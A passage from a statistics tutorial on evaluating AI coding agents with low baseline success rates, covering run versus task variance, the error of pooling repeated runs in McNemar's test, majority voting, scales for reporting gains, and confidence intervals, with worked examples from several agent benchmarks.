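evaluations per agent. The factor of 2 is there because both agents' scores are noisy.

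| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest entries are optimistic. A researcher cannot estimate σ from one evaluation per agent, so they would have to take it from an earlier experiment and assume that it still applies.

A more important limit is that the calculation holds the 500 tasks fixed. It gives the number of runs needed to tell which agent is better on those tasks, but it doesn't account for how much the answer would change with another 500. Suppose the gap between the agents' true success rates has a standard deviation of 20 points from task to task. With 36 runs each, run noise has a standard error of only 0.35 points, but the choice of tasks adds one of 0.89 points. The power to detect a 1-point gain on tasks of this kind is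 then about 18% instead of 80%, and unlimited runs would raise it only to about 20%.

### Task variance and run variance

To handle both kinds of noise at once, let pᵢ and qᵢ be the true success rates of the baseline and the new agent on task i, meaning their averages over unlimited runs. The task variance is the variance of qᵢ − pᵢ from one task to another. The run variance is the average over tasks of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), the noise in one run of each agent. With N independent tasks and K runs per agent on each, the variance of the mean paired difference is

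(task variance + run variance / K) / N.

Adding tasks reduces both parts, while adding runs reduces only the second. Miller gives a slightly more general version that allows the two agents different numbers of runs. This is useful when the baseline success rate is low, because an agent that rarely succeeds usually has less run variance than a better one. In that case, extra runs are more useful for the new agent.

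With one run per task, the two parts add up to the share of discordant tasks minus the squared gain, which is the variance in the power formula for single runs. In the running example, that total is 0.094.

In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example uses a task variance of 1/9, but its assumptions imply 1/12, which gives 12.9 and 6.8 points instead. With either variance, most of the reduction comes from the first few additional runs.

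Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from the choice of questions and the noise from run to run for many pairs of models. Run noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from a single run. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the single-run standard error. Averaging five consecutive training checkpoints in that comparison raised the z statistic from 1.7 to 3.5.

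The data on coding agents show a similar pattern. If a researcher drew 500 new tasks for every evaluation, the variance of one agent's success rate p would be p(1 − p)/500. Bjarnason and colleagues' results show that the variance between evaluations on the same tasks averages about half of that, although ten evaluations give only a rough estimate for any single configuration. A paired comparison cancels out the difficulty that both agents share but keeps the run noise of both, so runs should account for more than half of the variance in the difference between their success rates.

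This may not hold for two agents with very different strengths. Wang's clearest result for coding tasks comes from two versions of one model, and the same tasks should be hard for both. A new scaffold that improves results on long tasks but worsens them on short ones would produce much more task variance. Wang also found that the balance between run noise and question noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

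Miller had predicted this effect of temperature. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. At temperature 0, and without rounding noise, it would always correctly answer the questions where its chance was above 50% and always get the rest wrong. The run variance would disappear, but the variance of the true success rates would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs could not reduce it.

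On some benchmarks, the choice of tasks adds much more uncertainty to an agent's score than variation between runs does. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent three times on 26 engineering problems. The standard deviation of its average score across runs was only 1.1 points on a 100-point scale. The correlation between repeated scores on the same task was 0.93, so almost all the variation was between tasks. On the 16 open-ended design tasks, the margin of error from the choice of tasks was about ±12 points, while the standard deviation between repeats was 2 points. More runs would barely improve the precision of that agent's score. A comparison with a second agent could be more precise if both struggled with the same problems.

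### More runs or more tasks

Two very different pairs of agents could have produced the results in the running example. In the first pair, both agents always solve the same two tasks and never solve another 62. On the remaining 16, outcomes vary between runs, and the baseline succeeds one time in eight while the new agent succeeds half the time. In the second pair, each agent's outcome on a given task is the same in every run. Both agents solve three tasks, only the baseline solves one, only the new agent solves seven, and neither solves the other 69.

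A single run of the first pair would give, on average, the same counts as the second (3, 1, 7 and 69), and both pairs have success rates of 5% and 12.5%. The total variance is also 0.094 in both, but in the first pair 0.022 of it is task variance and 0.072 is run variance, while in the second all of it is task variance. The table shows the resulting standard errors of the gain, in percentage points, when the tasks are a sample from a larger population.

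| Design | Runs per agent | Variable outcomes | Fixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 1 run each | 80 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 80 tasks, 3 runs each | 240 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 80 tasks, 10 runs each | 800 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 240 tasks, 1 run each | 240 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 800 tasks, 1 run each | 800 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When outcomes vary between runs, the approximate power to detect the 7.5-point gain is 59% with one run per task, 88% with three and 97% with ten. Exact tests are limited by how few tasks show a difference between the agents, and repeated runs raise that number from about eight with one run of each agent to about 13 with three. When outcomes are the same on every run, the number stays at eight however often the agents run, and only adding more tasks can help.

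For the same number of runs, using new tasks is always at least as good as repeating old ones. Researchers usually repeat tasks for practical reasons. If a benchmark has 80 tasks, for example, writing another 160 would cost far more than running the existing ones again.

A second run of each agent gives a first idea of which situation applies. If outcomes are variable, the baseline's result would change on three or four tasks and the new agent's on about eight, while if outcomes are fixed, no result would change. More generally, half the share of tasks on which an agent's two runs have different results is an estimate of its run variance. With three runs, the estimate is a third of the share of tasks with mixed results.

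The average of a few runs still contains noise, so the observed differences between agents vary more from task to task than the true differences do. Subtracting the run variance divided by K corrects the estimate of task variance. Wang tested this on pairs of models with five runs per question. Without the correction, the estimated task variance was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions, because a larger sample does not remove this bias. The correction is needed only for planning. A test of the gain itself should use the uncorrected differences, because the remaining noise also affects the measured gain.

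### Runs counted as separate tasks

After three runs on 80 tasks, a researcher has 240 pairs of results and may be tempted to give all of them to McNemar's test. This treats the data as if they came from 240 different tasks. The variance in the calculation is then

(task variance + run variance) / (N × K),

which wrongly divides the task variance by K as well, so the p-value is too small. Miller warns against this pooling too.

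How much too small depends on s, the task variance's share of the total for one run. Pooling understates the variance by a factor of 1 + s(K − 1). This is the design effect for related tasks, with the runs of one task as the group. For two agents that are equally good on average, a pooled test at the 5% level would give false alarms at approximately these rates:

| Task variance as a share of the total | 3 runs per task | 10 runs per task |
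|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% | 6% | 8% |
| 20% | 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 17% | 40% |
| 100% | 26% | 54% |

The 3% row corresponds to Wang's two versions of one model, and the 20% row corresponds to question noise half as large as run noise. Pooling three runs of very similar agents therefore does little harm, but pooling ten runs of agents with different strengths could produce a false alarm about half the time.

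The error arises only when the claim is about a population of tasks. If a researcher wants to know which agent is better on these 80 tasks only, the choice of tasks adds no randomness. When the agents have the same success rate on every task, each disagreement between independent runs is equally likely to favor either agent, so pooling the disagreements is correct. When the agents have the same average success rate but do well on different tasks, the pooled test is slightly conservative for the fixed set. A p-value that is valid for a claim about the benchmark can therefore be far too small for a claim about software repair in general.

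### Three runs on 82 engineering tasks

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) published both kinds of analysis for the same data in *AgentRewind*. Their system lets a stuck agent return to an earlier point in its work, with its files restored. They compared it with three other strategies on 82 engineering tasks, using two models and running each combination three times. For each model and competing strategy, they tested the success rate and a measure of partial progress, for 12 comparisons in total.

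The main analysis averaged the three runs of each task and applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the 82 per-task differences. After a correction for multiple testing, 11 of the 12 comparisons were significant. The exception was the comparison of success rates on the smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, between AgentRewind and a strategy that restarts the task with notes from earlier attempts. AgentRewind succeeded in 126 of 246 runs and the restart strategy in 106, a difference of 8.1 percentage points, but the corrected p-value was 0.102.

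Treating every run as a separate pair made all 12 comparisons significant, with no p-value above 0.009. McNemar's test on the pooled runs gave p-values of 0.013 or less for all six comparisons of success rates. These p-values are uncorrected, but the correction does not explain the discrepancy, because it left the p-value of 0.102, the largest of the 12 p-values, unchanged.

Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the run-level test produces significant results too easily, and they rightly put the task-level results first. They still present the run-level results as a check that confirms their conclusions, but a test with this bias cannot confirm much. The run-level results do suggest that, with GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind probably beats restarting on these 82 tasks. The evidence that it would do so on other tasks of this kind is weak. The other 11 comparisons do not have this problem, because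 they were significant in the task-level test.

Results were quite unstable between runs, even at temperature 0. Across all tasks, strategies and models, the three runs ended with the same verdict in 74.7% of cases. In the other 25.3%, the pass/fail verdicts split two to one, which has a sample variance of 1/3, so the average run variance was 0.084 per agent. The repeated runs were therefore useful, as long as the analysis did not count them as new tasks.

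### Tests that keep each task's runs together

Averaging by task is the simplest remedy. Each agent gets one average score per task, and the researcher applies a paired test to the N differences, preferably a sign-flip test on the mean when the benchmark is small. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example with five tasks. In a single evaluation, one configuration led another by 0.054 points on a scale from 0 to 1, entirely because of a 0.300 lead on one task. After three repeats, the difference on that task was zero and the average lead was 0.0035. A paired t-test gave t = 2.41, below the 2.78 needed for significance with five tasks. A sign-flip test could not have reached significance with so few tasks.

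A cluster bootstrap resamples whole tasks, keeping all of each task's runs together. If every task has the same number of runs, this is equivalent to an ordinary bootstrap of the task averages. Some analysts also resample the runs within each chosen task, but this counts part of the run noise twice.

Resampling tasks accounts for run noise even with one run per task, because each task's result already includes that noise. Liu and colleagues say their bootstrap intervals cover only the variation between tasks, and they treat run noise as something to add. This understates what the intervals cover if the noise is independent from task to task, but it would be justified for noise that affects a whole evaluation at once, such as a slow machine. The bootstrap's main weakness at a low baseline is that it is unreliable when only a few tasks show a difference. Extra runs help with this only if they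 reveal differences on more tasks.

A clustered McNemar test needs only the number of successes. Let Dᵢ be the new agent's successes on task i minus the baseline's. Then

z = ΣDᵢ / √(ΣDᵢ²).

With one run per task, each Dᵢ is +1, −1 or 0, and the clustered statistic reduces to the usual formula, (b − c)/√(b + c). If the running example came out identically three times, Dᵢ would be +3 on seven tasks and −3 on one. The clustered test would give z = 18/√72 = 2.12, the same as for a single run, while the pooled test would give 18/√24 = 3.67.

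The clustered test also has the advantage that its differences Dᵢ do not depend on how runs are paired. In a pooled McNemar test, pairing the two agents' runs differently can change the number of disagreements and hence the p-value. But the clustered test relies on a normal approximation, so when few differences are non-zero, it is safer to flip the signs of whole tasks' differences and count how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

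If the tasks come in groups, such as bugs from one software project, the project should be the unit of analysis. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors does this by adding up the products of every pair of differences within a group. It also accounts for repeated runs if all of a project's tasks and runs are in the same group.

Mixed logistic models are the most flexible option. They describe the log-odds of success on task i as

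β₀ + β₁ × (new agent) + uᵢ + vᵢ × (new agent),

where "new agent" is 1 for the new agent and 0 for the baseline. The term uᵢ is how easy the task is for the baseline, and vᵢ is how much the new agent's advantage on that task differs from its typical advantage. Researchers often leave out vᵢ. The model then assumes that the advantage is the same on every task, apart from chance, and its p-values can be too small for much the same reason as pooled ones.

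These models can handle unequal numbers of runs, several agents, and task properties such as length. They are harder to use when the baseline success rate is low. If the baseline agent never succeeds, the estimate of β₁ tends to infinity. If most tasks are never solved by either agent, the usual assumption that uᵢ is normally distributed fits poorly. The model also estimates an odds ratio, which the researcher has to convert back into success rates. For two agents with equal numbers of runs on 80 tasks, averaging by task is easier to check and loses little.

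### Majority voting and weak agents

Some researchers instead reduce several runs to a single pass or fail, counting a task as solved if the agent succeeds in at least two of three runs. This gives data that suit McNemar's test, but it changes the quantity being compared. An agent with a chance p of success in each run passes the vote with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

| Chance in one run | At least one of three | Majority of three | All three |
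|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 65.7% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 97.3% | 78.4% | 34.3% |

Majority voting over three runs lowers an agent's expected success rate on any task it has less than a 50% chance of solving, and raises it when the chance is higher. If a baseline agent had a 5% chance of solving each of 80 tasks and a new agent had a 12.5% chance, voting would reduce their success rates to 0.7% and 4.3%. The new agent would then solve between three and four tasks on average, usually too few for a significant exact McNemar test. The absolute gain would fall from 7.5 to 3.6 points, while the relative gain would rise from 150% to about 490%. Averaging the three runs instead would keep the 7.5-point gain and reduce its standard error.

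Voting can also increase the gain or leave it unchanged. With the variable outcomes described earlier, the new agent has a 50% chance of success on 16 tasks. Voting leaves that chance unchanged but lowers the baseline's from 12.5% to 4.3%, so the gain grows from 7.5 to 9.1 points. With fixed outcomes, voting changes nothing. The published gain would therefore depend on how success is spread over the tasks as well as on how often each agent succeeds.

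An earlier version of the benchmark by Liu and colleagues scored agents with three runs by their median run on each task, which had a similar effect on graded scores. When scores are pass or fail, the median is the same as a majority vote. Using the median lowered the weakest agent's score from an average of 11.8% to 9.8% and raised another agent's from 17.8% to 19.9%.

The share of tasks solved at least once can be more informative than the average success rate when a reliable checker can recognize correct solutions, as with formal proofs. Wang gives the example of one model that has a 10% chance of solving each problem and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has a much higher average, but the first would solve every problem given enough attempts.

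Users can rarely take a majority vote over graded runs, because they do not know which runs passed. They can instead choose the most common answer, which may lead to a different result. Suppose an agent gives the correct answer in 30% of runs and a different wrong answer in each of the others. With enough runs, the correct answer would be the most common, but a majority vote over the graded results would mark the task as failed.

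## Measuring the size of a gain from a low baseline

Significance tests do not measure the size of a gain. When both agents fail most tasks, how large the gain appears depends heavily on the scale. In the running example, a researcher could accurately report the increase from 4 to 10 solved tasks as a 7.9% gain or a 150% gain.

### One result on six scales

In this table, p is the baseline's success rate (5%) and q is the new agent's (12.5%). The discordant counts are b = 7 wins and c = 1 loss for the new agent.

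| Measure | Formula | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | q − p | 7.5 points | How many more tasks in every 100 does the new agent solve? |
| Ratio | q / p | 2.5 | How many times as many tasks does it solve? |
| Relative gain | (q − p) / p | +150% | By what percentage does the number of successes rise? |
| Normalized gain | (q − p) / (1 − p) | 7.9% | By what percentage does the number of failures fall? |
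| Odds ratio | [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)] | 2.7 | By what factor do the odds of success rise? |
| Ratio of discordant tasks | b / c | 7 | How many tasks does it win for each one it loses? |

A company with a fixed list of jobs would care most about the absolute gain, because it gives the number of extra jobs done. Someone who has to repair every failure by hand might prefer the normalized gain, since failures fall from 76 to 70. The odds ratio mostly interests people who fit logistic models. Odds are successes divided by failures, so they rise from 4/76 to 10/70. NCSS's *Two Proportions* explains that the odds ratio is close to the plain ratio when success is rare. The odds ratio therefore adds little here.

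The ratio of discordant tasks is also an odds ratio, which PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* calls the conditional odds ratio. If every task were equally hard and the agents' outcomes were independent, both odds ratios would estimate the same number. They differ here (2.7 and 7) because the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. The 7 describes only the eight tasks on which the agents disagree, so it doesn't mean the new agent is seven times as good.

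The measures also respond differently to the choice of tasks. Adding 80 tasks that neither agent can solve, or 80 that both always solve, would change some of them a great deal:

| Measure | Original 80 tasks | With 80 impossible tasks | With 80 easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | 7.5 points | 3.75 points | 3.75 points |
| Ratio | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.07 |
| Normalized gain | 7.9% | 3.8% | 7.9% |
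| Odds ratio | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Ratio of discordant tasks | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Hard benchmarks often contain tasks that no current agent can solve. Adding more of these tasks shrinks the absolute and normalized gains but does not change the plain ratio.

### When a ratio is the right measure

A ratio is sometimes the most useful measure of a gain from a low baseline, even though it can make the gain look exaggerated. If a reliable checker can recognize correct results, users can discard failures and compare agents by the cost of each success. One success takes an average of 20 attempts at a success rate of 5%, but only 8 at 12.5%. A team searching for software vulnerabilities or formal proofs would therefore get 2.5 times as many results for the same money, provided that both agents cost the same per attempt. The same 7.5-point gain from a baseline of 50% would only reduce the average from 2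 attempts to about 1.7.

This argument works best when there is a steady supply of new tasks. If the team has only one problem and the baseline never solves it, more attempts won't help.

Ratios also suit some kinds of improvement. If a faulty tool ruins half of an agent's otherwise successful runs at random, repairing it doubles the success rate on easy and hard tasks alike, though the absolute gain is larger where the baseline is higher.

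### Small denominators

The problem with ratios at a low baseline is that the denominator is a small count, which could easily have come out differently. With the new agent's 10 successes held fixed, a change of one task in the baseline's result has these effects:

| Tasks the baseline solves | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25 points | +100% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 7.5 points | +150% | 7.9% |
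| 3 | 8.75 points | +233% | 9.1% |
| 0 | 12.5 points | undefined | 12.5% |

An agent with a true 5% chance of solving each of 80 independent tasks will solve between one and eight of them about 97% of the time. If a second agent solves 10, its relative gain over the first will be between +25% and +900% in those cases. The first agent will solve none about 1.7% of the time, and the relative gain is then undefined. Some researchers avoid dividing by zero by adding a small number to each count, but the ratio then depends mostly on the number they add, so it's better to report the counts themselves, as in "10 against 0".

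Estimated ratios are also too high on average, because the ratio rises more when the baseline solves one task fewer than its average than it falls when the baseline solves one more. Suppose the other agent solves ten tasks and the baseline is equally likely to solve three or five. The average of 10/3 and 10/5 is 2.67, while dividing ten by the baseline's average of four gives 2.5. If the running example's observed rates were the true ones, the average ratio over many repetitions would be about 3.1, excluding those where the baseline solved nothing.

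The ratio of the new agent's success rate to the baseline's is biased upward even when the agents are equally good. If two independent agents each have a 5% chance of solving each of 80 tasks, the ratio averages 1.31, excluding runs where the baseline solves none. The new agent therefore looks 31% better on average, and swapping the labels would make the baseline look 31% better instead. At success rates of 50%, the bias is only about 1%. Absolute gains don't have this bias, although selecting only the statistically significant ones introduces a different bias.

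Researchers who combine ratios from several benchmarks should therefore average the logarithms of those ratios. A doubling and a halving then cancel out, whereas the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. Zeros remain a problem because the logarithm of zero is also undefined.

### Intervals for the absolute gain

A confidence interval gives a range of true gains that are reasonably compatible with the results. Over many repetitions, 95% intervals should contain the true gain 95% of the time. Coverage is the proportion of intervals that actually contain it.

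The simplest paired interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/N] / N.

For the running example, this gives 7.5 ± 6.7 points, or 0.8 to 14.2 points. The formula works well only when the agents disagree on many tasks, because it estimates both the gain and its standard error from those disagreements. Suppose the true gain is 7.5 points but the new agent, by bad luck, wins only two tasks and loses none. The estimated gain and standard error are then both too small, and the interval of −0.9 to 5.9 points excludes the true gain.

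If both agents fail all 80 tasks, the simple interval has zero width, as if the experiment had proved the agents equally good. Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures for single models on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, where some simple intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) compared ten intervals for paired data on 9,100 combinations of true probabilities and sample sizes, with 10 to 100 pairs each. The simple 95% interval contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average, and almost never in the worst case. An exact interval that treated the number of disagreements as fixed contained it only 78% of the time on average. Fixing that number is reasonable when testing whether two agents differ, but the size of the gain also depends on how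 often they disagree.

Newcombe's simplest good method builds the interval from the two success rates in three steps:

1. Find a Wilson interval for each agent. This is the set of true rates r for which the observed rate is within 1.96 × √[r(1 − r)/N] of r. It is 2.0% to 12.2% for the baseline and 6.9% to 21.5% for the new agent.
2. Calculate the correlation φ between the agents' outcomes, with a correction that makes it smaller when it is positive. In the example, the correction reduces φ from 0.43 to 0.35.
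3. Combine the distances from each observed rate to its limits. The gain's lower limit is 7.5 − √(x² − 2φxy + y²), where x is the distance from the new agent's rate down to its lower limit (5.6 points) and y is the distance from the baseline's rate up to its upper limit (7.2 points). The gain's upper limit uses the other two distances and adds the square root.

The resulting interval is 0.1 to 15.9 points. In Newcombe's calculations, this method's coverage averaged 97% and never fell below 90%. If both agents failed all 80 tasks, it would give an interval of about ±4.6 points, which is much more sensible than an interval of zero width.

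Toshiro Tango published another good interval in the same year. It contains every possible gain θ that a score test would not reject. The test compares the observed lead with the lead expected under θ, and calculates the standard error as if θ were true:

|b − c − Nθ| / √{N[2s + θ(1 − θ)]} ≤ 1.96.

Here s is the most likely probability that only the baseline solves a task, given θ. Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the formula for it:

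s = {√[B² + 8Ncθ(1 − θ)] − B} / 4N, where B = (2N − b + c)θ − b − c.

When θ is zero, the left-hand side of the inequality is the absolute value of the asymptotic McNemar statistic, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that test is significant.

| Interval | Running example |
|---|---|
| Simple | 0.8 to 14.2 points |
| Bonett–Price | −0.1 to 14.7 points |
| Newcombe | 0.1 to 15.9 points |
| Tango | 0.7 to 16.0 points |
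| Exact, with disagreements fixed at eight | −0.5 to 9.9 points |

The Bonett–Price interval uses the simple formula but adds one imaginary win for each agent and two tasks to the total. It is the easiest of the better methods to calculate by hand.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2014), in *Recommended tests and confidence intervals for paired binomial proportions*, recommend Tango's score interval and two simpler intervals with closed-form formulas. The simulation studies that Erdoğan and Gülhan review disagree on which method is best, although several favour score intervals for small samples. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, report that different methods usually give similar results with more than 50 pairs, unless the data are sparse. They call data sparse if one discordant count is much smaller than the other or if both success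 rates are near 0% or 100%, and the running example meets both conditions.

Here, the method determines whether zero lies just inside or just outside the interval, as the version of McNemar's test determines whether the result is significant. All the intervals except the last are consistent with a true gain of either 1 point or 14 points. A reader deciding whether to adopt the new agent should care much more about that range than about whether it includes zero.

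Readers can sometimes recover an interval that a paper left out. Hirji and Fagerland show how to reconstruct the paired table from the two rates, the number of pairs and the p-value. In the running example, rates of 5% and 12.5% on 80 tasks give b − c = 6. An asymptotic McNemar p-value of 0.034 corresponds to z = 2.12, so b + c = (6/2.12)² ≈ 8, which gives seven wins and one loss. The reconstruction requires an accurate p-value and the name of the test.

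### Intervals for ratios

The usual interval for a ratio starts on the logarithmic scale, where errors are more symmetric. If the new agent solves x tasks and the baseline solves y, the interval is

ln(x/y) ± 1.96 × √[(b + c)/(xy)].

The standard error of the log ratio is √[8/(10 × 4)] = 0.447. To convert back from logarithms, we divide and multiply the ratio of 2.5 by 2.4, which gives an interval from about 1.04 to 6.0. The relative gain is therefore 150%, with an interval from 4% to 500%, and a headline of "150% better" without the interval would not show how uncertain the estimate is.

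The same variance can be written as 1/10 + 1/4 − 2 × 3/(10 × 4). The largest term, 1/4, comes from the baseline's four successes, and the last term is the reduction due to the three tasks that both agents solve. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the baseline, so running it more times can be very valuable if its outcomes vary from run to run.

Fagerland and colleagues recommend a score interval for the ratio too, or one that combines two Wilson intervals. In the example, the score interval is 1.08 to 6.3, which differs little from the result of the logarithmic formula. The score method is more useful when the baseline solves nothing. With 10 successes against 0, the logarithmic formula fails, while the score interval has a lower limit of about 2.6 and no upper limit. That is a reasonable description of a clear improvement of unknown size.

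The conditional odds ratio is even less precise. *Paired contrasts*, the documentation for ratesci, an R package that calculates most of these intervals, analyzes the study of 21 children that also had a 7-to-1 split. Its mid-p interval for the odds ratio, inverted to put the larger count in the numerator, runs from about 1.08 to 159. The running example has the same interval because the interval depends only on the discordant counts. One loss is too few to tell whether the true ratio of wins to losses is 3 or 50.

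Normalized gain equals 1 minus the ratio of the two agents' failures, or 1 − 70/76. Applying the logarithmic formula to failures gives an interval of 0.6% to 14.6%, which is close to the simple interval for the absolute gain. The large number of failures makes the denominator stable.

### A Bayesian alternative

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small evaluations. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before the results are known, and updates it with the data. Their method for paired results has four steps:

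1. Draw 10,000 possible combinations of two success rates and a correlation. The rates are equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, and the correlation is usually positive.
2. Calculate how likely each combination was to produce the observed paired table.
3. Draw again from the 10,000 combinations, choosing each in proportion to that likelihood.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences between the two rates.

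In simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, these intervals had close to the intended coverage, even on the small samples where the simple paired interval and the bootstrap fell well short.

The main comparison favours their method because they drew the true success rates from the distribution that the method uses as its prior, which gives Bayesian intervals the right average coverage by construction. The tests where the prior was wrong are more informative. In one, both true rates averaged about 17%, and the Bayesian intervals still approached the intended coverage at least as quickly as the simple ones. Others fixed one rate at 95% and the other at 95%, 92% or 87%. Since the method treats successes and failures symmetrically, these are also tests of 5% against 5%, 8% or 13%, and the last pair is very close to the running example. The two methods had similar coverage when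 the rates were equal, but the Bayesian one was more robust when they differed.

These results are good evidence against the simple interval, but not against Newcombe's or Tango's, which the paired comparison did not include. Bowyer and colleagues mention a related interval by Newcombe for unpaired data, and their main objection is that it is harder to implement and missing from standard libraries.

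Their simulations also show that ratios can be unstable. When two models were evaluated independently, the exact method for the odds ratio gave an infinitely wide interval in 17% of comparisons with 10 questions and 1.9% of those with 100. Most of these models had moderate success rates, so infinitely wide intervals would be more common with a baseline near zero.

The Bayesian approach has the advantage of giving the probability that one agent is better, which a p-value does not. A simpler model than theirs shows this. Suppose that, before seeing any results, we treat the new agent's true share of wins among the disagreements as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After seven wins and one loss, the probability that this share is above half is 502/512, or 98%. The remaining 2% is exactly half the two-sided mid-p value, and the same relationship holds for any pair of counts.

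That figure depends on the prior, which gives even odds that the new agent is better and treats very lopsided splits as no less likely than even ones. Someone who has seen many new scaffolds make almost no difference should put more prior weight near an even split, and would be less convinced by the same result. The prior also affects estimates of the gain's size. With a separate uniform prior on each agent's success rate, the posterior means are 6.1% and 13.4%. The absolute gain hardly changes, but the ratio of the rates falls from 2.5 to 2.2.

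### Added skills on 87 tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of how the scale changes a ranking. It tested 18 combinations of models and scaffolds on 87 tasks, with three runs of each task with skills and three without. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or reference files, that an agent can read while it works. The average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, and every combination improved.

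The baselines ranged from 16.0% to 51.5%. All are well above the 5% in the running example, but the range is wide enough for each scale to produce a different ranking. The ranks below are out of all 18 combinations.

| Model and scaffold | Without skills | With skills | Absolute gain (rank) | Relative gain (rank) | Normalized gain (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 points (1) | 79% (4) | 38.1% (2) |
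| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 points (11) | 93% (1) | 20.5% (joint 12) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 points (2) | 69% (6) | 38.7% (1) |
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 points (12) | 31% (14) | 32.6% (5) |

MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-5.5 in OpenHands had almost the same absolute gain from skills. MiniMax M2.7's relative gain was three times GPT-5.5's, but GPT-5.5's normalized gain was considerably larger. A claim that skills help weak models most, or strong models most, could therefore reflect only the choice of scale.

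The effect can be even larger on individual tasks. Skills raised the success rate on one caching task from 1.9% to 94.4%. Each condition had 54 runs, so successes rose from 1 to 51, a relative gain of 5,000%. A second success without skills would have cut that gain to 2,450%. On an intrusion-detection task, the rate rose from zero to 81.5%, so the relative gain is undefined. The absolute gains of 92.5 and 81.5 percentage points describe both results well.

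### Testing the case for normalized gain

Li and colleagues report normalized gain alongside the absolute gain. The measure comes from physics education, where Richard Hake used it to compare classes that started a course with different test scores. Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review* argues that normalized gain "enables comparison across different baselines", and recommends making the benchmark's paired approach standard practice for evaluating additions to agents.

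The normalized gain would be the right measure if an improvement turned the same share of failures into successes at every baseline and never turned successes into failures. An improvement that fixed 20% of failures would then raise a success rate from 5% to 24% or from 50% to 60%, and the normalized gain would be 20% in both cases. Skills do not quite meet the second condition, because average success rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks.

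The 18 combinations allow a rough test of whether normalized gain corrects for the baseline. If it does, the average normalized gain should be about the same for low and high baselines.

| Average gain | Six lowest baselines (16% to 30%) | Six highest baselines (41% to 52%) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 17.2 points | 13.4 points |
| Relative | about 71% | about 30% |
| Normalized | 23.1% | 24.7% |

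Normalized gain does best on this test, which gives the reviewers some support. However, it ranged from 4.9% to 33.2% within the low group alone, so the averages could be close by chance. It's also possible that stronger models use skills better, and then a good measure should show a difference.

The results by subject area are similar. In finance, skills raised the success rate from 19.1% to 33.3%, and in mathematics from 45.7% to 55.4%. The relative gains were 74% and 21%, but the normalized gains were almost identical at about 18%. The benchmark has only nine finance tasks and eight mathematics tasks, so these figures are weak evidence about either field as a whole. Evaluating Evals makes the same criticism of an earlier version of the benchmark, where the largest gain, 51.9 percentage points in healthcare, came from two tasks.

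### Normalized gain near 0% and near 100%

Near a baseline of zero, normalized gain is almost the same as absolute gain, because it divides the absolute gain by the largest possible improvement, which is close to 100 percentage points. An improvement from 1% to 2% has a normalized gain of 1.01%, and one from 5% to 6% has 1.05%. These values don't show that the first agent doubled its successes while the second increased them by only a fifth. At a low baseline, normalized gain avoids the instability of ratios but adds hardly any information to the absolute gain.

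Normalized gain also makes losses look small. If a change to the running example's baseline turned all four of its successes into failures, the normalized gain would be −5.3%, while the relative gain would be −100%. Normalized gain is therefore a poor main measure for ablations of weak agents.

Normalized gain has the same problem near 100% that relative gain has near zero. An agent that improves from 78 to 79 of 80 tasks has a normalized gain of 50%, because it removed one of two failures. If the baseline is 79, one more success gives +100% and one fewer gives −100%. The measure is undefined when the baseline is perfect. An improvement from 10% to 55% also has a normalized gain of 50%, although it adds 45 successes per 100 tasks and is supported by far more evidence.

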